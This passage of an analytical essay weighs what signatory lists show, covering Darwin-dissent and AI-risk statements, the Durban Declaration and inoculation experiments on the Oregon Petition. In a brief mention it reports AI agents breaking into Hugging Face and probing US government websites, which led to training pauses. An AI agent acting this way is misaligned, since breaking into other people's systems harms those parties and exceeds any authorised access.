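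The Discovery Institute's supporters argue that fear keeps the list short. David Klinghoffer said that the signers "have all risked their careers or reputations", according to The College Fix, and the biologist Douglas Axe blamed peer pressure for other scientists' silence in the institute's 2019 press release. Klinghoffer also cites fear to argue that the signers represent a larger number of skeptics. The New American, a conservative magazine, quotes him on the "private skeptics" who are "acting self-protectively". In a forum discussion of the Why Evolution Is True post, one commenter objected that Project Steve's signers run no professional risk.

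The fear of speaking out has some basis, but the risk varies a good deal between signers. Scott Minnich, a microbiologist at the University of Idaho, told The College Fix that people had often accused him of being "anti-science", and a young biologist without a permanent post might well keep quiet. David DeWitt, who said that colleagues hide their doubts for fear of repercussions, chaired a department at Liberty University, an evangelical institution where a biologist would probably be in more trouble for defending Darwin. Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University, said most of his peers had never heard of the list. If so, those peers could not have punished anyone for signing it.

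A rough calculation suggests how far fear might have reduced the number of signers. If the United States has two million science PhDs and 2% of them reject evolution, as in Pew's survey of AAAS members, there are 40,000 doubters, or about 38 for each of the 1,043 people on the list in 2019. Klinghoffer's multiplier could therefore be large. But even with nothing to fear, at most 8% of eligible Steves have signed Project Steve, so there are at least 12 eligible people for every signer. On these figures, fear could have shrunk the Dissent list by a factor of about three. Counting everyone in Pew's survey who sees divine guidance in evolution as a doubter would raise this factor to about 15. NCSE's better publicity probably accounts for part of the difference in signing rates.

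Asking people in a way that protects them would give better evidence. In a list experiment, a pollster gives half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.15, about 5% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they are. The institute could also check whether scientists become more likely to sign after they retire, when they have less to lose.

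Without such a test, fear can explain any number of missing names. If most American scientists were secret doubters, each signer would have to represent nearly a thousand of them, and the doubters would also have to have misled Pew, even though it published only totals. The institute doesn't claim this. When NCSE launched Project Steve, the institute's spokesman Mark Edwards told the National Association of Science Writers that the institute recognised most scientists were Darwinians.

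### Did the company heads want publicity?

Critics of the Statement on AI Risk worried instead that signing was too attractive. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the statement "a media stunt" in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She thought it made AI companies' technology look more powerful than it was and distracted people from present harms such as surveillance and biased systems. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought companies like OpenAI wanted to steer attention away from how they obtained their data.

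Others suspected that the companies wanted favourable regulation. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the industry's leaders had proposed rules that "would further cement their power". Two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system for the most capable models, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one. A week before it, according to Vice, he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over a law that would require it to summarise the copyrighted material in its training data. He seems to have wanted only the rules that suited him, though someone who sincerely feared extinction might also think that summarising copyrighted material would do nothing to prevent it.

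The charge that signatories were promoting their companies doesn't work well against the academics. Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal with no large AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and when Andrew Ng later blamed big technology companies for the talk of extinction, Hinton replied that he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. Leaving was a bigger sacrifice than signing, though probably a smaller one at 75 than it would have been at 40. Professors can also gain attention and grants by warning of disaster, and many safety researchers depend on donors who share their fears. Still, these interests differ from Altman's, and a wish to promote OpenAI would not explain why Bengio signed.

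The companies' defenders add that firms don't usually warn people about their own products. If a cigarette company had announced in 1955 that smoking causes cancer, the admission would have been strong evidence because the company stood to lose by it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a customer or investor may conclude that a system capable of ending humanity can also write good software, while a cancer warning gives nobody a reason to buy cigarettes. The company heads also promised nothing by signing, so they risked little beyond embarrassment.

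Some signatories held the view before they had anything to sell, which is better evidence of their sincerity. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A wish to advertise ChatGPT can't explain that, or why so many of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey shared the concern.

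As a harder test, Lazar and colleagues proposed that if the industry's leaders really believed that current systems or their successors might kill everyone, they should "immediately shut down their data centres". But a company that stops alone may lose its business while its rivals build the same systems a few months later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but each firm loses by going first. A chief executive who carries on could sincerely believe the warning but be unwilling to stop alone, or could be using the dilemma as an excuse.

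The companies' actions in 2026 don't settle the matter either. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but in February it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic kept the promise only while doing so required little sacrifice.

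Both companies later paused some work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, which it announced in August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, which the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed US government websites. Unlike signing a statement, these pauses were expensive, but a company that had never believed AI posed an extinction risk would also have stopped to find out why its software was attacking other people's computers. The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity, the broken pledge is weak evidence against it, and neither shows much about what a chief executive thought when he signed in May 2023.

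### Refusals and counter-letters

Refusing to sign can be as self-interested as signing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, published his objection in *Existential Risk?* a week after the statement. He respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, and he planned to talk to people who might change his mind. Ng also ran businesses that taught AI and invested in it, and strict rules could have hurt them. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and so had much to lose from licensing. But he had argued publicly against such fears in 2019, well before Meta released those models, which is as good a sign of sincerity as Altman's 2015 blog post.

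Ng cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought that a large, quiet majority of AI researchers didn't share the alarm. AI Impacts' survey that autumn only partly supports this view. The median respondent put the risk at 5%, which doesn't suggest great alarm but is far from no meaningful risk.

People who disagreed with the 2023 warnings wrote their own letters. Days after the pause letter appeared, Bender and three people who had written a well-known critique of language models with her published a reply, which said the real harms came from what companies were already doing. In July the British Computer Society, a professional body, published a letter with more than 1,300 signatures that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. In October Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement in defence of open AI models, and both LeCun and Ng signed it.

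The British Computer Society's letter had more than three times as many names as the Center for AI Safety's statement had at its launch, but that is no reason to believe it. The Society had an interest too, since the letter called for professional standards in AI and the Society earns money by certifying computing professionals.

### Asking for a ban, and asking for brakes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement than the one from 2023. Signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A Center for AI Safety newsletter reported over 50,000 signers. The public could sign online, so the base population was again almost everyone, and the famous names are more reliable than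 the tens of thousands of obscure ones.

Most people had nothing to lose by signing, but an OpenAI employee who signed was calling for a ban on her employer's stated goal. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not sign this one. This fits the suspicion that they endorse concern only when they have nothing to lose, but they could also have thought that no government would be able to enforce a ban.

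On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warn of "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324.

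The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi also quotes AI researcher Andrew Trask's calculation of how many employees had signed by that evening. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
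| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The figure in the last row is too high, because the letter lists the employer as "Google" and includes signers from other parts of the company. Both the staff numbers and the signers include many people who do no research, such as a recruiter and an account executive who signed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the share of leading researchers who signed was probably much higher.

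akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from launch day, counts 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Readers can't check the anonymous quarter and have to trust the organisers. The organisers did know the real identity of at least one disguised signer, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon". He said he had signed under his own name and they decided that his nickname was "cooler".

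Signing in secret suggests that some employees feared consequences, but it also shields them from most of those consequences. Even the named signers probably risked less than it seems. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. That may partly explain why Anthropic's share was the highest, although the company also attracts people who already worry about AI.

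The companies may have stood to gain if the request was granted. Fortune (2026) explains that the aim is to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such rules would reduce the risk of a disaster and also make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

A sponsor's interests can influence a text even when most signers have no such interests. *Brussels Declaration*, a paper about a statement on science and policy, makes this point about the tobacco and alcohol industries. The declaration treated vested interests as potentially useful if disclosed, a view the tobacco industry had long promoted, and it attracted support from senior scientific advisers to public institutions.

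The mild wording of "Pacing the Frontier" helped it attract signatories. Zvi thinks its organisers got about as much support as they could for a text that strong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised it as "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while many signatories had the end of humanity in mind.

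Employees of the same companies have signed letters that were riskier for the signatories. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns about their employers. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose his shares in it as a result. In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

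Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. His resignation is much better evidence than his signature that he believes his warning, though it doesn't make him any more likely to be right.

### The Durban Declaration

Organisers can also try to keep people with a stake in the claim off a list. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was consulting people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, among them the American biologist Peter Duesberg. Scientists responded with the Durban Declaration, which Nature published that July. Its signers affirmed that the evidence that HIV causes AIDS was "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". Sidley (2000), in *Mbeki dismisses "Durban declaration"*, reported over 5,000 signatories.

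According to the text in Nature, signers had a medical degree, a doctorate or the equivalent, and the organisers had asked scientists who worked for commercial companies not to sign. Drug companies stood to profit if governments accepted that HIV causes AIDS, so this was a sensible precaution. But *Genesis of the Durban Declaration* (2000) reproduces an invitation that the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson emailed on 22 June, in which he told recipients not to ask students but didn't mention company employees. Perhaps the organisers added the rule later or removed company employees' names themselves.

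The precaution did not satisfy critics. Roulette, in *The Durban Declaration*, still wrote of an "AIDS-industrial complex". Excluding employees does not address less direct interests, since a university scientist may have a grant from a drug company or a career built on HIV. But barring everyone with a career built on HIV would have excluded most of the experts.

The list would do rather badly on field relevance, because Wain-Hobson wrote to people in other fields, told them they had heard enough of the arguments to judge, and encouraged them to recruit colleagues ("The more the better"). The South African signatures are more informative. Jerry Coovadia, who helped to convene that month's AIDS conference in Durban, said that 160 scientists in the country had signed, including most of those who worked on HIV there, according to Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes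 AIDS* (2000). He was not a neutral source, but if he was right, the list shows what most of a small group of specialists thought. The South African government reportedly pressed scientists there not to sign, so they also risked more than a professor in London did.

People who denied that HIV causes AIDS also had a list. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* quotes its text, which calls for "a thorough reappraisal of the existing evidence", much as the Dissent list calls for careful examination of Darwin's. Many of its signers had no qualifications in virology, epidemiology or even basic biology, and its supporters also presented themselves as underdogs facing an established orthodoxy. Some of them did suffer for their views. Duesberg was wrong to reject HIV as the cause of AIDS, but he lost much of his research funding in the years after he first did so, and he probably suffered more for his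 opinion than most of the 5,000 did for theirs.

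## Does warning readers about a list change its effect?

Few people who see a signatory list look up the signers' fields or ask how many others could have signed, but someone else could check these things and warn them beforehand. Psychologists call this inoculation because readers first get a weakened version of a misleading argument along with a refutation, much as a vaccine contains a weakened virus. Several inoculation experiments have used the Oregon Petition as the misleading argument, and they provide unusually direct evidence of how that list affects readers.

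### The petition against a pie chart

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about six common arguments against climate science. The most familiar and most persuasive was that there is no scientific consensus on human-caused climate change. The Oregon Petition makes this argument, so the researchers used a copy of it, with the source removed, in their main experiment.

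The participants were 2,167 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read one or more messages, and then estimated again. One message was a pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists agree.

| What participants saw | Average estimate afterwards | Change in points |
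|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| Pie chart | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| Petition | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| Pie chart, short warning, then petition | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, short and detailed warnings, then petition | 83.9% | +12.7 |

The petition is almost no evidence of what climate scientists think. It still lowered the average estimate by nine points, even though people who read only the petition rated it just 3.7 out of 7 for how convincing it was.

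The petition also cancelled out the pie chart's effect. The University of Cambridge quotes van der Linden as saying that conflicting messages can leave people "feeling back at square one". But the two messages don't really conflict, because hardly any of the people eligible to sign the petition are climate scientists.

The petition had much less effect on what people believed about the climate itself. The 2017 paper reported no notable effects on most such beliefs. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed data from the 755 people who had seen either the petition alone or the word puzzle, and found small effects. Support for action on climate change was 5.24 on a seven-point scale among those who saw the petition and 5.44 among those who didn't. Those who saw the petition also believed slightly less in human-caused warming and worried slightly less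 about it. Logemann and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, but all five measures differed in the direction they had specifically predicted.

### What the warnings told people

In the short warning, van der Linden and colleagues told participants that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest that scientists disagree, and then repeated that climate scientists hardly disagree at all. This preserved about a third of the pie chart's effect. In the detailed warning, they told people that some of the petition's signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of signers had a background in atmospheric or climate science. People who read both warnings kept about two-thirds of the effect.

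The warnings also worked for Republicans, who raised their estimates by 6.9 points after the short warning and 10.8 after both. Without a warning, Republicans who saw the pie chart and then the petition lowered their estimates by 8 points, while Democrats and independents hardly changed theirs. That difference is uncertain because the experiment included only 390 Republicans, about 65 in each group.

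The detailed warning taught people to judge a list by looking for false names. This is not a very good test, because false names also got onto the 2019 climate warning, which was sound.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the warnings. Everyone who read a warning had already seen the pie chart, and then read again that scientists agree. Perhaps they resisted the petition because they had heard about the consensus twice. The study had no group that read a warning without the pie chart, or saw the pie chart twice without a warning, either of which would have tested this.

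Williams and Bond (2020) gave some support to this doubt in *A preregistered replication of “Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change”*. They repeated the experiment with 792 people from Mechanical Turk, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. They confirmed that the consensus message raised people's estimates, and that estimates also rose when a warning came before the petition. But they could not confirm that a warning protected people better than the consensus message alone.

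### A warning about cigarettes

A warning about one petition is of limited use, since campaigners can start another. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) therefore tried a warning that never mentioned the Oregon Petition. It explained how campaigners use "fake experts", people who seem to have relevant expertise but don't. The main example was an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians said Lucky Strike cigarettes were "less irritating". The warning then compared this with tactics used in the climate debate.

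The researchers divided 392 Americans into four groups and asked each participant for an estimate of scientific agreement at the end.

| | Did not read the petition | Read the petition |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Warning | 50.4% | 51.6% |

Cook and colleagues report that the petition had no statistically significant effect on average, but that test combined people who had read the warning with people who hadn't. For the two unwarned groups, the published means and standard deviations imply that the petition lowered estimates by 10 points (95% interval about 2 to 18), close to the nine-point fall in the earlier experiment. The benefit of the warning is less certain. Among people who read the petition, those who had been warned gave estimates seven points higher (95% interval about −1 to 15).

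The effects also depended on participants' politics. After reading the petition, strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of human-caused warming, while people with little enthusiasm for free markets became more accepting. The warning removed this polarising effect. Cook and colleagues suggest that free-market supporters resent being misled because they see it as violating their freedom to be well informed. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it. The pattern itself also needed confirming, because each group had fewer than a hundred people.

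Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, tried to replicate the earlier finding with 629 people in Germany. They concluded that the petition, with or without a warning, had "hardly any effect". Participants estimated scientific agreement at 77.5% in the control group and 75.0% after seeing the petition without a warning. FORRT's *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records this as a failure to replicate.

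In Schmid-Petri and Bürger's analysis, warned participants gave estimates of scientific agreement about three points higher than the others did, a statistically significant difference. The American pattern was also less likely to appear in the German sample, whose members already believed that most climate scientists agree. Of these participants, 63% had degrees, and few strongly supported unregulated markets. A petition may do little to change such people's estimates even if it lowers those of Americans who are unsure what scientists think.

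### How long does a warning last?

People may read a warning long before they see a petition, so Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020), in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, showed participants the Oregon Petition a week after the consensus message and the warning. The effect of the consensus message had partly faded by then, but the effect of the warning had not. A week is still short compared with the two decades that people have been citing the petition.

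Logemann and colleagues reanalysed data from the 207 participants in that experiment who had seen the consensus message without a warning. Those who read the petition a week later estimated scientific agreement at 83%, compared with 90% for those who didn't. The petition lowered estimates but was far from cancelling the effect of the consensus message, which it had done in 2017. The difference may be partly because the participants leaned left, with only 13% Republicans.

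Larger studies of climate messages have had mixed results. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six kinds of message on 6,816 people and found almost no evidence that any of them protected against disinformation. ScienceUpFirst's *a registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, a summary of research on 13,000 Americans, reports that the most successful messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. These messages changed beliefs but not donations to environmental causes. Because they contained both elements, their success doesn't show that the warning was necessary.

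The evidence is more consistent for the consensus figure than for the warning. The figure raised estimates in both the 2017 experiment and the preregistered replication, while adding a warning gave an extra benefit in only some studies.

### Better judges or more suspicious readers?

A warning could work by teaching readers to tell sound lists from misleading ones, an ability psychologists call discernment, or by making them distrust every list. Suppose readers normally believe 70% of sound lists and 50% of misleading ones.

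| | Sound lists believed | Misleading lists believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| A warning that improves discernment | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| A warning that spreads distrust | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

A researcher who showed people only misleading lists would see belief fall by 20 points after either warning and might call both warnings successful. The Oregon Petition experiments have this weakness because none of them included a sound list.

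The American and German experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether the cigarette warning made people distrust experts in general. If it did, people who read the warning without the petition should have trusted climate scientists less than the control group did. In the American experiment, their estimate of scientific agreement was four points lower than the control group's, but the 95% interval extends from about 12 points lower to about 3 points higher. In Germany, their estimate was 1.5 points higher. Average trust in climate scientists, on a five-point scale, differed by no more than 0.03 in either country. There is therefore little sign that the warning caused general distrust, though the American sample was too small to rule it out.

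Cook and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing discernment. They gave Americans a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarian scientists equal space. Some participants first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to hide the extent of scientific agreement. This warning lowered their trust in the contrarians (from 3.38 to 3.20 on a five-point scale) and left their trust in climate scientists almost unchanged. But because it presented people who dispute a consensus as suspect, participants may have learned whom to distrust without getting better at judging evidence.

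In a preregistered experiment, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned participants about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food, and measured which headlines they clicked on. Participants became less likely to click on unreliable headlines, but no more likely to click on reliable ones. This made their reading more reliable on balance, which is better than avoiding all news about the subject. But their choice of headlines doesn't show whether they could assess a list of experts in an article.

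Research on misinformation in general has addressed the problem more directly. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach people how misinformation works. They measured players' ability to tell true from false headlines separately from their general readiness to call a headline false, and found that the games had mainly increased the latter. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon and colleagues, 2025) pooled a larger set of experiments and found better discernment without more general suspicion. Its larger dataset deserves more weight, even though van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who helped develop these methods, were among its authors. However, most of these experiments used news headlines,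 which are not much like a list of a thousand names.

Researchers could easily test this directly by warning half the participants, showing each participant either the Oregon Petition or the 2019 climate warning, and asking how well the list reflects scientific opinion. The detailed warning used in 2017 might well lower trust in both lists, since both included false names and many signers from other fields. A warning about the number of people who could have signed might do the same. Telling readers to look for a survey of the same field should do more to help them tell the lists apart, because a survey would support the climate warning and contradict the Oregon Petition.

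### The missing experiment on AI

None of these experiments used a statement about AI, and there seems to be no well-known experiment on how the Statement on AI Risk or the pause letter changed readers' opinions. The closest is probably Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In it, headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people in the United States and Britain more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Emily Bender's worry that warnings of extinction distract the public, but it doesn't show what expert signatures add to such a warning.

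The climate results may not carry over to AI. Van der Linden and colleagues could counter the petition by citing 97% agreement among climate scientists, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. A general warning about fake experts would also be hard to apply, because eminent computer scientists are on both sides. A reader who took it to mean that long lists are tricks might dismiss the Statement on AI Risk and underestimate how many researchers share its concern.

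Researchers could measure this by asking people, before and after they read the statement, what share of AI researchers give extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents did. This question would be a harder test of judgement than the climate version, because almost anyone who raises their estimate of agreement about warming gets closer to 97%, while a reader of the AI statement could easily go from too low to too high.
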